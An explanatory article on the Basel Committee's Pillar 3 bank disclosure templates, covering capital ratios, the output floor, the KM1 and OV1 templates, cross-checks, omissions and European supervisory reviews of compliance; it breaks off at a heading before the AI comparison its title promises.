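# Pillar 3 disclosure templates for banks, and whether fixed formats could make frontier AI developers comparable

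## What Pillar 3 is and why banks must publish their risks

Pillar 3 is the part of the international rules on bank capital that requires banks to publish figures about their capital and risks. The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial supervisor KNF. The Committee wants to narrow the gap between what a bank knows about its own risks and what outsiders know. Under Pillar 3, banks fill in numbered forms called templates, with defined rows and columns, so that an investor can find the same item in two banks' reports and compare them. The Committee's *Disclosure requirements*, the standard now in force, runs to more than 200 pages and covers subjects from bad loans to staff pay and cryptoassets.

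### From a loan to a capital ratio

Many of the published figures concern capital, which is roughly the shareholders' part of the money a bank uses to fund its loans. The rest is money the bank owes to others, such as deposits and bonds. When a borrower fails to repay, the shareholders lose first, and depositors are safe as long as the loss is smaller than the capital. The highest-quality kind is Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital, in which the Basel Committee counts common shares, the premium investors paid for them, retained earnings and other disclosed reserves, after certain adjustments.

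Take a bank so small that it has made a single loan of $100, using $95 from depositors and $5 from shareholders. If the borrower pays back only $97, the depositors still get all their money and the shareholders have $2 left. Whether $5 is enough depends on how likely such a loss is, so regulators do not simply compare the $5 with the $100. They first multiply the loan by a risk weight, a percentage that rises with the riskiness of the borrower. The product is the loan's risk-weighted assets (RWA), and the bank's CET1 ratio follows from it:

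RWA = amount of the loan × risk weight

CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ RWA

Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, regulators set the weights, often based on borrowers' grades from credit rating agencies. A loan to a BBB-rated government has a weight of 50%, so the $100 loan counts as $50 of RWA and the bank's CET1 ratio is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. If the loan had a different weight, the same $5 of capital would give a different ratio.

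| Borrower of the $100 | Risk weight | RWA | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with an A rating | 30% | $30 | 16.7% |
| Government with a BBB rating | 50% | $50 | 10.0% |
| Government without a rating | 100% | $100 | 5.0% |
| Government with a rating below B– | 150% | $150 | 3.3% |

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets a minimum CET1 ratio of 4.5%, so the bank that lent to the weakest government in the table would be in breach. Two broader measures of capital have higher minimums (6% and 8%), and buffers apply on top of these. Unlike the bank in this one-loan example, a real bank adds up the RWA of all its loans, then adds RWA for market risk (from changes in market prices) and operational risk (from things like fraud and system failures).

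Even the weights that regulators set vary slightly between countries. Some countries do not let banks use credit ratings to determine which weight applies. In those countries, a loan to a bank in the safest of three grades has a base weight of 40%, compared with 30% for a loan to an A-rated bank where ratings are allowed. A country may also let its banks use a lower weight for loans to its own government in its own currency.

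### Internal models and the three pillars

A bank can ask its supervisor for permission to replace the standard weights with an internal model, meaning its own method of estimating risk. For credit risk, this is called the internal ratings-based approach. The bank grades its borrowers itself and uses its own estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default, in the capital calculation. Suppose the one-loan bank's model gives the BBB-rated government a weight of 25% instead of 50%. RWA fall from $50 to $25 and the CET1 ratio doubles from 10% to 20%, even though the loan, the borrower and the shareholders' $5 have not changed.

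The higher ratio may be justified, since a bank can know more about its borrower than a rating agency does, or it may come from an optimistic model. An outsider who sees only the 20% cannot tell which.

This is the main reason disclosure became part of the capital rules. The Committee introduced the internal ratings-based approach in Basel II, its 2004 agreement, which it divided into three "pillars". Pillar 1 contains the minimum capital requirements, including the ratio above. Pillar 2 is supervisory review, in which a supervisor examines the individual bank and can demand more capital than the minimum. Pillar 3 is market discipline, for which banks publish enough information for outsiders to judge their capital and risks. In the Basel II text, available from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Committee wrote that such disclosures had "particular relevance" because internal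 methods gave banks more discretion over their own capital requirements. The Federal Reserve and other US regulators took a similar view in the notice proposing their version of the rules, where they described disclosure as an important complement to capital requirements that would depend heavily on banks' internal systems.

Under Basel II, banks with internal models had to publish both their risk estimates and the actual outcomes, to let readers check old estimates against later losses. The Committee made some of these disclosures a condition for using the internal method, so a bank that didn't publish them could lose its lower capital requirement. Other omissions had weaker consequences, ranging from "moral suasion" by national supervisors to fines. The Committee did not intend extra capital requirements to be a general penalty for failing to publish.

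In 2017 the Committee also agreed to limit the benefit of the models directly. Under its output floor, which countries may phase in, a bank's total RWA may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. For the one-loan bank, 72.5% of $50 is $36.25, so the bank must use that figure instead of $25, and its ratio drops from 20% to 13.8%. The floor applies to the total and not to each loan, so a larger bank can still use very low modelled figures for some of its assets. In an illustration by the Basel Committee, the model gives RWA of 5 for a class of assets for which the standardised approach gives 32. The bank's total is 76 with models and 140 without them, and the floor raises the 76 to 101.5. The floor therefore reduces the difference that a model can make but leaves a good part of it in place. A country can avoid the problem and still comply with the Basel framework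 by not allowing internal models at all.

### Market discipline

*Pillar 3 disclosures*, a Bank of England article (Calver and Owladi, 2017), divides market discipline into monitoring and influencing. Monitoring means that shareholders, creditors and depositors follow a bank's risks. Influencing means that they act on what they learn and the bank changes its behaviour as a result. If the depositors of the one-loan bank learn that its borrower is in trouble, they can ask for a higher interest rate or take their money elsewhere, and either makes the risky loan more expensive for the bank.

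The Basel Committee had described these channels well before Basel II. Investors may sell the bank's shares or bonds, which lowers their price and makes it more expensive for the bank to raise new funds. Trading partners may ask for more collateral or do less business with the bank, and in the extreme case nobody will do business with it at all. The Committee's *Enhancing Bank Transparency* (1998) also argues that managers who know outsiders will see their risks have a reason to control them in advance. If that is right, discipline can work without visibly moving prices, which makes it hard to measure.

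All of this depends on transparency, and the Committee warned in the same document that disclosure does not necessarily lead to it. A bank is transparent only if readers can rely on what it publishes and use it to assess the bank. The Committee added that the figures must rest on sound principles of measurement, properly applied. A bank could publish every number its supervisor asks for and remain opaque if the numbers come from a model that nobody outside the bank can evaluate.

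Readers also need a reason to study a bank's risks. Calver and Owladi point out that a depositor whose money the state guarantees, or a bondholder who expects a government rescue, gains little from doing so.

One argument for legally requiring banks to publish is that they would otherwise publish less than is best for society. A sound bank has some incentive to publish voluntarily, because investors should fund it more cheaply if they can see its strength. But some of the benefit goes to others, through greater confidence in the market. Banks are also likely to be more tempted to hide bad news in a crisis, when outsiders need the information most. A second argument is that a bank's figures are comparable only if its competitors use the same definitions, and banks have neither a mechanism nor much incentive to agree on them. The first argument supports compulsory disclosure in general, but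 only the second supports templates in particular.

Disclosure also has drawbacks. News that a bank is drawing on emergency loans from the central bank could frighten its depositors and worsen the cash shortage that made the loans necessary. Large volumes of impenetrable data can make the useful figures hard to find.

### From lists to templates

Basel II listed the items banks had to disclose in numbered "tables", but it had no templates, and each bank decided how to present the items. For example, a bank had to break down its lending by region, but it could define the regions to match how it managed its business. It had to sort borrowers by default risk into "a sufficient number" of grades. Management chose where to publish the information, and the Committee did not require an external audit. Calver and Owladi judged that this freedom made banks much harder to compare and made it easier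 for them to obscure their position.

Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, investors funded risky and sound banks on similar terms because they could not tell them apart and thought well of banks in general. Once confidence broke, lenders still could not tell which banks were sound, so they became unwilling to deal with banks, and funding costs rose even for the healthier ones.

In July 2009 the Basel Committee strengthened the disclosures on market risk and on securitisation, the bundling of loans into securities that investors can buy. In its *Revised Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2015), the Committee concluded that, even with these additions, Pillar 3 had failed to promote the identification of banks' material risks. It also found that banks had not provided enough comparable information for outsiders to judge one bank's capital against another's.

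That verdict is good evidence about the quality of the reports, but much weaker evidence about whether disclosure can prevent a crisis, because Pillar 3 had hardly begun when the crisis came. The United Kingdom did not fully implement Basel II until 2008, and investors there had already priced bank risk badly for years without the disclosures that Pillar 3 would later require.

The 2015 revision introduced the templates, with a fixed format for the most important figures and a flexible one for others. For credit risk, Basel II had five flexible tables, while the new standard had five flexible tables and ten fixed templates. The Basel Committee (2015) said the revision would let market participants compare banks' risk-weighted assets, and that it focused on making internal models more transparent. Banks were to publish their first reports in the new form for the end of 2016.

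The Basel Committee revised the requirements twice more. Its *Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2017) brought its scattered disclosure rules together in one framework and added a brief "dashboard" of a bank's key ratios. Its *Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2018) added templates in which a bank reports the RWA from its internal models beside the RWA that the standardised approaches would give.

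Of all these additions, the 2018 comparison most directly addresses the problem created by internal models. The one-loan bank would have to show its modelled $25 next to the standardised $50. A reader could then see how much of the bank's high capital ratio depended on the model, but not whether the model or the standard weight was more accurate.

### Which banks must comply

The Basel standard applies to internationally active banks at the level of the whole banking group, not to each subsidiary. Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. Its members decide by consensus and commit to putting the standards into their own national rules. The standards are minimums, so members may go further.

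A template therefore binds a bank only after a legislator or supervisor with power over that bank has adopted it. In the European Union, Pillar 3 takes effect through the Capital Requirements Regulation and the accompanying directive. Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, adjusts the Basel rules to Canadian conditions, and its *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* describes adoption of the Committee's 2017 capital reforms as uneven across countries. US regulators have proposed rules to implement the last of those reforms, but the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* still lists these rules as proposals.

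India provides a recent example of how a Basel standard becomes law. On 30 July 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (2026), the country's central bank, issued final directions on Pillar 3 under the Banking Regulation Act of 1949. Indian banks already published Pillar 3 information on older forms, and the central bank wanted greater consistency with the Basel requirements. Much of the new text repeats the Committee's wording. The departures from it are small but have practical effects:

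- Every commercial bank must publish, including banks without a stock exchange listing.
- A senior officer must attest in writing that the bank followed its internal controls in preparing the disclosures. The Committee wants this officer to be "ideally" at board level, whereas India makes board level compulsory, with an adjustment for branches of foreign banks.
- The Committee expects a bank to publish its Pillar 3 report together with its financial report. Indian banks may take up to seven working days longer for reporting periods up to March 2029.

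The directions take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first quarterly disclosures will cover the quarter ending in June 2027, more than ten years after the Committee's starting date for the original templates. Even then the Indian set may have gaps. In *RBI issues Basel Pillar 3 Disclosures for Banks* (2026), a press release issued the same day as the directions, the Reserve Bank of India said it will issue the templates on market risk, operational risk, leverage and two kinds of derivatives risk separately.

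## How a template is built and filled in

Most of the Basel disclosure standard consists of forms. According to the Basel Committee's *Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure* (2025), a consultation paper on publishing the same data in files that software can read, there are 82 forms: 15 for text only and 67 for figures or a mixture of figures and text. There were 40 in 2015, and part of the increase comes from older disclosure rules that the Committee moved into Pillar 3 in 2017. Strictly speaking, only the mainly quantitative forms are templates. The Committee calls the mainly qualitative ones "tables", and banks can choose their layout.

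Each template has a short code. The two that give the quickest view of a bank are KM1, which contains its key metrics, and OV1, which summarises its risk-weighted assets (RWA). Every bank under the standard must complete both each quarter, in a fixed format.

### The parts of a template

A template has a heading with six standard entries, then a grid of numbered rows and lettered columns. The definitions and the links to other templates are below the grid. In KM1, the Basel Committee uses these parts as follows:

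| Part | Function | In KM1 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the template exists | An overview of the bank's regulatory metrics |
| Scope of application | Which banks must complete it | All banks |
| Content | What kind of data it holds | Each metric at the end of this quarter and of the four before |
| Frequency | How often banks publish it | Quarterly |
| Format | Whether banks may change the layout | Fixed |
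| Accompanying narrative | What banks should explain in words | Significant changes in any metric, and their causes |
| Grid | The cells for the figures | 34 rows and five columns |
| Instructions | How to calculate particular rows | For example, which rows leave out the output floor |
| Linkages | Which cells must equal cells elsewhere | 23 of the 34 rows have a link |

Some other templates apply to fewer banks. KM2, on the funds that could absorb losses if a bank failed, is only for global systemically important banks, whose collapse would do the most damage to the financial system. The templates that compare modelled with standardised RWA are only for banks with internal models. Templates also differ in how often banks must publish them. Of the Basel Committee's 40 forms of 2015, four were quarterly, 22 half-yearly and 14 annual. A bank that publishes accounts only once a year must still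 publish its quarterly templates as soon as practicable. If its annual accounts come out five weeks after the year-end, it has at most five weeks after the end of a quarter to publish that quarter's templates.

The definitions determine which row an exposure belongs in. For example, credit risk in row 1 of OV1 excludes counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a contract such as a derivative defaults before it has paid. Counterparty credit risk goes in row 6. Without such a rule, one bank could count its derivatives in row 1 and another in row 6. Both would report the right total, but readers couldn't compare the two banks' lending.

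A cell's address consists of the template, the row and the column, so KM1:4/a is total RWA at the end of the latest quarter. An analyst who wants this figure for 50 banks can look in the same cell for each one. This makes the banks comparable in format, but they are comparable in measurement only if they produced the figure in the same way. Even the instructions for KM1 allow some variation. In row 13, which is for total exposures without risk weights, a bank enters either the amount at the end of the quarter or an average, depending on national rules.

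### Fixed and flexible formats

When the Basel Committee introduced templates, it wanted to make banks comparable but still let managers describe the risks particular to their bank. It therefore reserved the fixed format for figures it considered essential for analysing a bank's capital requirements. Half of the 40 forms were fixed and half were flexible.

In a fixed template, the bank must complete the fields according to the instructions. It may delete a row or column that is irrelevant to its business or would not give readers useful information, but the other rows must keep their numbers. It may also add sub-rows for more detail without changing the prescribed numbering. The Basel Committee recommends adding rows to OV1, where the rows for counterparty credit risk are divided by the method for measuring exposures. The extra rows would show the method for weighting exposures, so that readers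 can reconcile OV1 with a more detailed template. If a bank adds metrics to KM1, it must define each one and explain its calculation in full, and it may not use them to replace the prescribed ones.

In a flexible template, a bank can use the Committee's layout or one that suits it better, provided that the information is comparable and equally detailed. LI1, a flexible template from 2015, connects the items on a bank's balance sheet to the categories in the capital rules. Its rows have to follow the bank's own balance sheet, so a reader can match them line by line with the bank's accounts, but another bank's LI1 may have different rows.

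Banks also have more freedom over where they publish a flexible template. They may put it in their annual report, for instance, if the Pillar 3 report directs readers to the exact page and paragraph. For a fixed template they may do this only under four conditions:

- The other document has equivalent content and presentation.
- It covers the same group of companies.
- Its publication is mandatory.
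- The law restricts the supervisor's power to demand the same information twice.

A fixed format restricts banks, but regulators can still change it. In the 2015 version of OV1, operational risk was in row 19 and total RWA in row 25. They are now in rows 24 and 29, so anyone building a long data series from old reports has to match the old row numbers to the new ones.

National authorities also change the templates. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the country's bank supervisor, will apply the current Basel templates to larger Australian banks from 1 January 2027, with a list of modifications. Under APRA's *Prudential Standard APS 330 Public Disclosure*, banks need not report Tier 1 capital, a broader measure than CET1, but must add a line for RWA from interest rate risk in the banking book (broadly, ordinary loans and deposits), for which the Basel version of OV1 has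 no row. Anyone comparing an Australian bank's total RWA with a foreign bank's therefore has to check what each total includes. A bank may also make minor changes where the Basel form and Australian rules conflict, but it must notify APRA in advance and explain the change to readers.

### OV1 and the output floor

OV1, the overview of risk-weighted assets (RWA), has 29 rows and three columns. Column a shows RWA at the end of the latest quarter, column b shows RWA one quarter earlier, and column c shows the minimum capital requirement, which is normally 8% of column a. The main rows are types of risk. Below many of them are "of which" rows for the different calculation methods, which show how much of the total comes from internal models. For some risks, national rules produce a capital charge instead of RWA. The bank converts the charge to RWA by multiplying it by 12.5, which is 1 divided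 by 8%.

Consider an invented bank on 31 March 2028, with all amounts in billions of dollars. It has CET1 capital of 12 and no other capital. With its internal models, its RWA are 80, but they would be 120 if it used only standardised approaches. Under the Basel Committee's output floor, it must use whichever is higher, the 80 or 72.5% of the 120:

Floor = 72.5% × 120 = 87

Floor adjustment = 87 − 80 = 7

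CET1 ratio = 12 ÷ 87 = 13.8%

Pre-floor CET1 ratio = 12 ÷ 80 = 15.0%

In OV1, with an invented division of the 80 between types of risk, the bank's figures look like this:

| Row | Item | a: RWA, March 2028 | b: RWA, December 2027 | c: Minimum capital, March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit risk | 66 | 66 | 5.28 |
| 2 | Of which: standardised approach | 16 | 16 | 1.28 |
| 5 | Of which: advanced internal ratings-based approach | 50 | 50 | 4.00 |
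| 20 | Market risk | 4 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 21 | Of which: standardised approach | 4 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 24 | Operational risk | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 26 | Output floor applied | 72.5% | 70% | |
| 27 | Floor adjustment before transitional cap | 7 | 4 | |
| 28 | Floor adjustment after transitional cap | 7 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 29 | Total | 87 | 84 | 6.96 |

The bank has no derivatives, securitisations or investments in funds, so it has deleted those rows and a few others it does not need. Total RWA are still in row 29 and are the sum of rows 1, 20, 24 and 28 (66 + 4 + 10 + 7 = 87). The sum excludes row 27 because including it would count the adjustment twice.

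Under the Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements*, the floor percentage in row 26 starts at 50% in 2023, rises by five percentage points a year to 70% in 2027, and reaches 72.5% in 2028. For the invented bank, the 65% floor of 2026 would be 78, which is below its pre-floor RWA of 80, so the floor would have no effect. At 70%, the floor is 84 and adds 4 to RWA, as column b shows. In a country with a different calendar, row 26 would have a different percentage, and an identical bank could report a different total.

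The adjustment has two rows because a supervisor may cap it during the phase-in. The cap is 25% of the RWA before the floor. For the invented bank, the cap would be 20, which is more than the adjustment of 7, so rows 27 and 28 are the same. The cap would limit the adjustment for the bank in the Committee's illustration, whose RWA are 76 before the floor and 101.5 after it. Row 27 would contain the full adjustment of 25.5 and row 28 only 19, bringing total RWA to 95.

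A reader can also work backwards from OV1 by dividing the 87 by 72.5%. This gives 120, which is what the bank's RWA would be without internal models. The method works only when the floor raises the total and the cap does not limit the increase. In 2026 the adjustment would have been zero, so the reader would have had to find the 120 in the separate template that compares modelled and standardised RWA.

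### KM1 and its five quarters

KM1 summarizes the whole bank. The top rows give capital, RWA and the ratios between them. The next rows give the buffers on top of the minimum, followed by the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures regardless of their riskiness. The last rows cover liquidity, showing whether the bank has enough assets it can quickly turn into cash and enough stable funding. Some rows, such as 1a and 5a, are for banks still phasing in the effect of newer loan-loss accounting rules on their capital, and give the figures as if the phase-in were complete.

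The distinctive feature of KM1 is that each metric appears for five quarter-ends in a row. Suppose that the invented bank's capital and business have been exactly the same for a year. The rows that matter most for the floor would then be:

| Row | Metric | a: March 2028 | b: Dec 2027 | c: Sept 2027 | d: June 2027 | e: March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CET1 capital | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
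| 4 | Total RWA | 87 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 4a | Total RWA (pre-floor) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | CET1 ratio | 13.8% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 5b | CET1 ratio (pre-floor) | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

A change in regulation lowers the CET1 ratio in row 5 by half a percentage point in early 2028, although the bank is no riskier than before. Row 5b shows that the bank did not lose money or make riskier loans, which a reader could not tell from row 5 alone. In its narrative, the bank should name the regulatory change as the cause.

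The Basel Committee's 2017 capital reforms required banks to publish their ratios both with and without the floor, and in 2018 the Committee added this requirement to the templates. The pre-floor ratio is useful for comparing banks whose countries are at different stages of phasing in the floor, because it removes that difference. But it also removes the floor's limit on internal models, so a bank with an optimistic model looks better in row 5b, which shows the pre-floor ratio, than in row 5.

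Row 12 shows how much CET1 capital the bank has left after meeting its minimum requirements. This bank has no other kind of capital, so it must use CET1 to meet the whole 8% minimum for total capital, not just the 4.5% minimum for CET1. Subtracting 8% from its 13.8% CET1 ratio gives an entry of 5.8%. In the full template, the reader could compare this with row 11, the total of the bank's buffer requirements, which is at least 2.5% for every bank.

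Banks know the quarter-end date in advance, so they can temporarily reduce their transactions around it and publish a higher leverage ratio. The Basel Committee wrote in 2018 that it was concerned about this "window dressing". KM1 now has two versions of the leverage ratio, in rows 14c and 14d, that use average values for securities financing transactions (roughly, short-term loans backed by securities), so a bank gains little in those rows by cutting these transactions for only a few days. The liquid assets and net cash outflows in rows 15 and 16 are also averages, based on daily figures over the quarter. Capital and RWA are still measured on a single day.

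### How the links work

Below the grid, many templates list cells that must agree with cells elsewhere. The following table applies some of these links, as set by the Basel Committee, to the invented bank. CC1 covers the composition of capital, CR4 covers credit risk under the standardised approach, and CR6 covers credit risk under the internal ratings-based approach.

| Link | Invented bank |
|---|---|
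| KM1:4/a = OV1:29/a | 87 = 87 |
| KM1:4a/a = OV1:29/a − OV1:28/a | 80 = 87 − 7 |
| KM1:1/a = CC1:29/a | 12 = 12 |
| OV1:2/a = CR4:12/e | 16 = 16 |
| OV1:3/a + OV1:5/a = total of CR6, column i | 0 + 50 = 50 |

Anyone with the published report can make these checks. If the bank forgot to apply the floor and entered 80 in row 4 of KM1, its CET1 ratio would wrongly appear as 15.0%, and a reader could catch the mistake by comparing the 80 with the 87 in OV1. Readers can also compare reports from different dates, since column b of OV1 should repeat what the bank reported as its latest figure one quarter earlier.

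Template CC2 extends the links to the accounts. The bank starts from its published balance sheet and adjusts it to cover the companies that count for the capital rules. If these differ from the companies in the accounts, it has to list the ones that cause the difference. It then splits the balance sheet lines until each component of its capital is shown separately, and matches each component with a row in CC1. A reader can therefore follow the 12 in KM1 through CC1 and CC2 back to the financial statements.

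Figures in two templates can differ without either being wrong. The leverage figures in KM1 have to match those in the detailed leverage template only if both use the same basis of calculation. For securitisations, the RWA in OV1 can differ from those in the detailed templates, which show RWA before a cap on the capital charge is applied, so the reader has to compare the capital requirements instead.

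A bigger limitation is that the links only test whether the report is consistent, so they can't show whether the underlying estimates are sound. Suppose the invented bank's model is too optimistic, and the 50 in row 5 of OV1 should be 60. Its RWA before the floor would be 90, the floor of 87 would have no effect, and the true CET1 ratio would be 13.3%. The published report would still give a CET1 ratio of 13.8% and a pre-floor ratio of 15.0%, and all the links would hold because every template that uses the figure would contain the same wrong 50.

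### Responsibility for accuracy

Readers depend on the bank's own controls to catch errors of this kind. The Basel Committee requires at least the same internal review and control for the Pillar 3 report as for the management discussion and analysis, the part of the bank's financial report in which managers comment on the results. Auditors normally give their opinion on the financial statements and not on that commentary, and the chapter does not require an external audit of the Pillar 3 report.

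The bank's board must approve a formal disclosure policy that sets out the controls, and the bank must describe the policy's main elements in its year-end report or say where to find them. The board and senior management are responsible for keeping the controls effective. The senior officer attests only that the bank followed these controls, not that the CET1 ratio is 13.8%. A bank could follow its process and still publish a wrong figure if the process does not include a good test of the model.

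APRA goes further in several ways. The attestation must come from an "Accountable Person", a legal category in Australia's Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023, and the bank must include it in the disclosure. The bank must also ensure that its Pillar 3 figures are consistent with information that an external auditor has reviewed, or that the bank has published elsewhere or already given to APRA. If APRA is dissatisfied with the quality of the disclosures, it can order corrections or further information. It can also make the bank commission an independent audit, for example if it has reason to believe that the figures are misleading. APRA holds this power in reserve, so most reports may never undergo such an audit.

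### What a bank may leave out

A bank can omit part or all of a template if it considers the information would not be meaningful to users, for example because the amounts are immaterial. It then has to explain why, describe the portfolios concerned and publish their total RWA. If the invented bank left out a small foreign loan book with RWA of 0.5, readers would still learn that the book existed and accounted for 0.5 of the 80, and could judge for themselves whether it was too small to matter. The Basel Committee gives no numerical threshold for what counts as immaterial, so the bank makes the initial decision itself.

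In 2015 the Basel Committee identified ten templates for which it expects banks to consider how widely the requirement should apply. They included CR9, in which a bank compares its estimates of default with actual defaults, and MR4, in which it compares its estimates of possible trading losses with actual gains and losses. These are among the most useful templates for someone who doubts a bank's internal models, and the bank helps decide how much of its business they cover.

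A separate exception covers proprietary and confidential information. In exceptional cases, a bank may withhold a specific item if publishing it would reveal the bank's position or breach its legal obligations. It must then publish more general information on the same subject, and state in the narrative that it has left something out and why. Under APRA's more precise definitions, information is proprietary if sharing it with competitors would make the bank's investment in its products or systems less valuable. It is confidential if it concerns customers or others and the bank received it under a legal agreement or in a business relationship. APRA adds a third category, personal information under Australian privacy law.

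Banks can also object before a template is final, and some of their objections in 2018 succeeded. The Basel Committee had proposed that banks publish ten years of operational losses, and respondents warned that information about legal reserves, the money set aside for lawsuits, could damage a bank's legal position. The Committee kept the ten years of losses but let banks leave confidential information, including information about legal reserves, out of the accompanying narrative. Respondents also said that parts of the planned disclosures on credit valuation adjustment, the risk that derivatives lose value because the other side has become less creditworthy, were proprietary. The Committee dropped several items from those disclosures, including the bank's strategy for managing this risk and the types of hedges it uses.

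Unlike an omission by a single bank, a deletion of this kind keeps reports comparable, because all banks leave out the same item. But it also means no bank has to tell its readers that something is missing.

### The five guiding principles

The Basel Committee has agreed on five principles for Pillar 3 reports. They also apply to any additional information that a bank publishes voluntarily.

1. Disclosures should be clear. Readers should be able to find the important messages and understand them, with complex matters in simple language.
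2. They should be comprehensive, covering the bank's main activities and all significant risks, in both words and figures.
3. They should be meaningful to users. Banks should concentrate on their most significant current and emerging risks and avoid or remove information of no value to readers.
4. They should be consistent over time, so that readers can identify trends. Banks should explain any important change from earlier reports.
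5. They should be comparable across banks and countries, in both detail and presentation.

The five principles are not ranked, and they can conflict. The clearest conflict is between comparability and the second principle, under which the Committee wants disclosures to be flexible enough to reflect how a bank's managers assess and manage risk. Suppose one bank manages its corporate loans by industry and another by country. If each reports in its own way, readers learn how the managers think but cannot compare the figures. Using the same rows would make the figures comparable, but at least one bank would have to present its loans in a way its managers don't use.

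Using both fixed and flexible formats is one way to balance comparability with the bank's own perspective, and adding a narrative is another. Banks should explain significant changes, and anything else management thinks will interest the market, in whatever form they choose. APRA is stricter and requires a bank to publish additional information if the minimum disclosures do not adequately reflect how it assesses and manages its risks. This preserves both comparability and the bank's perspective, but makes the report longer.

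A report that covers all significant risks can easily become so long that the important messages are hard to find. In its version of the third principle, APRA warns against "voluminous disclosures" that do not help users, yet the same standard makes most of the Basel templates compulsory.

The third principle can also work against the fourth and fifth. A bank that deletes a row because its contents are no longer meaningful makes the report shorter, but it interrupts the series for anyone following that row and creates a gap in comparisons with banks that kept it. The reader also has to search the narrative to find out whether the missing amount is zero or small enough for the bank to consider it immaterial. The Basel Committee's proposal for machine-readable files would have banks mark such cells "na" instead of removing them, but banks could still delete rows from the report that people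 read. *Definitions and applications*, the version of the Committee's general disclosure rules that takes effect on 1 January 2027, also retains the right to delete rows.

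## Do banks complete the templates? Audits and the move to machine-readable data

A bank may leave information out of its Pillar 3 report if it explains why. European supervisors have several times checked whether banks follow this rule by comparing a sample of reports with the list of required items. They did so both when banks chose their own layout and after the Basel Committee introduced templates. These reviews don't show whether the disclosed information is correct.

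### The first reports

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) was the predecessor of the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that works on common rules and supervision for banks. For CEBS's *Assessment of banks' Pillar 3 disclosures* (2009), supervisors read the 2008 reports of 25 large banks, most of which were publishing under Pillar 3 for the first time. Twenty of the banks had their headquarters in the EU. None was American, because the United States had not yet implemented Basel II. The supervisors graded how much detail each bank gave on each subject:

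| Subject | Detailed | Some detail | Little detail | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk in general | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum capital requirements | 76% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Composition of capital | 68% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal rating systems | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Standardised approach to credit risk | 52% | 24% | 16% | 8% |

The amount of detail a bank publishes is only a rough guide to compliance, since a subject may be immaterial for some banks. Immateriality probably explains part of the low result for the standardised approach, because large banks calculated most of their credit risk with internal models. But one bank in the sample used the standardised approach and still published nothing about it.

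Banks also rarely explained their omissions. CEBS assumed the gaps it found were due to confidentiality, but only one bank had justified leaving out figures. That bank said the results would mislead readers because banks used such different approaches.

The banks' disclosures also differed in form. Twelve banks published a self-contained Pillar 3 report, six put the information in a section of their annual report, and seven published a separate document that supplemented the annual report. Some banks counted only the loans and other assets on their balance sheet as credit exposures. Some reported gross amounts, and others the amount they expected to be owed if the borrower defaulted. Someone who copied the "exposure" of several banks into one table could therefore be comparing different quantities.

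CEBS did not plan to issue guidance, and expected market discipline to spread the good practices it had found. This was somewhat circular, because investors need comparable reports before they can put much pressure on banks to make their reports comparable.

A year later, CEBS reviewed the 2009 reports of 24 mainly European banks. The banks had improved their disclosures, giving detailed information on counterparty credit risk and operational risk, for example. They still fell short on the composition of capital, collateral and other protection against credit losses, credit derivatives, and back-testing, in which a bank compares its earlier risk estimates with what actually happened.

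The EBA then took over the reviews and concentrated on the weak areas. For the EBA's *Follow-up review of banks' transparency in their 2010 Pillar 3 reports* (2011), national supervisors from ten countries examined 20 banks and gave each subject a score from 0 to 3:

- 0 for no information
- 1 for insufficient information
- 2 for disclosures that largely complied but lacked some aspects
- 3 for full compliance, with an asterisk for best practice

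A bank got a 3 only if it had published every applicable item, so a long and informative section with one omission got a 2. National supervisors discussed the scores with the banks. To reduce bias, small teams of supervisors also compared all the banks on a single subject. The results for the main subjects were:

| Subject | Insufficient | Could be improved | Adequate | Best practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
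| Composition of capital | 0% | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Securitisation | 0% | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Counterparty credit risk | 0% | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Protection against credit losses | 0% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Internal ratings-based approach | 5% | 65% | 20% | 10% |

The share of banks rated adequate or better rose in a year from 40% to 65% for the composition of capital, and from 20% to 50% for protection against credit losses. The sample changed slightly, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. But the EBA also made the scoring stricter, which should have lowered the results, so at least some of the improvement was probably real. The table does not represent the quality of whole reports, because the EBA chose these subjects for their earlier weaknesses.

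The poor result on internal models was mainly due to back-testing, which banks were least likely to disclose even though it would best help an outsider judge their models. Only seven of the 20 banks published back-testing figures, and only one of those seven went back more than three years. Some banks said the information was confidential, while others gave no reason. Without this requirement, the share of banks below "adequate" on internal models would fall from 70% to 30%.

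Even the banks that did publish back-testing figures were hard to compare. Some used the losses they had forecast at the end of 2009, and others used those they had forecast at the end of 2010. For actual losses, some used the year's charges for bad loans, and others used the total provisions on the balance sheet.

Banks also differed in how many risk grades they used for borrowers who had not defaulted, from two to 19. Some used "Tier 1" for capital before certain deductions, and others for capital after them. The EBA's main concern was that banks' disclosures needed greater harmonisation. It suggested that the rules might be partly responsible for the differences in presentation, because they prescribed no common format.

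External audits of the figures were rare. Nine of the ten countries did not require banks to have their Pillar 3 disclosures externally audited. Germany required auditors to examine the process behind the disclosures, but not to verify the content. Two banks, Intesa and BBVA, had commissioned an audit voluntarily.

### When banks scored themselves

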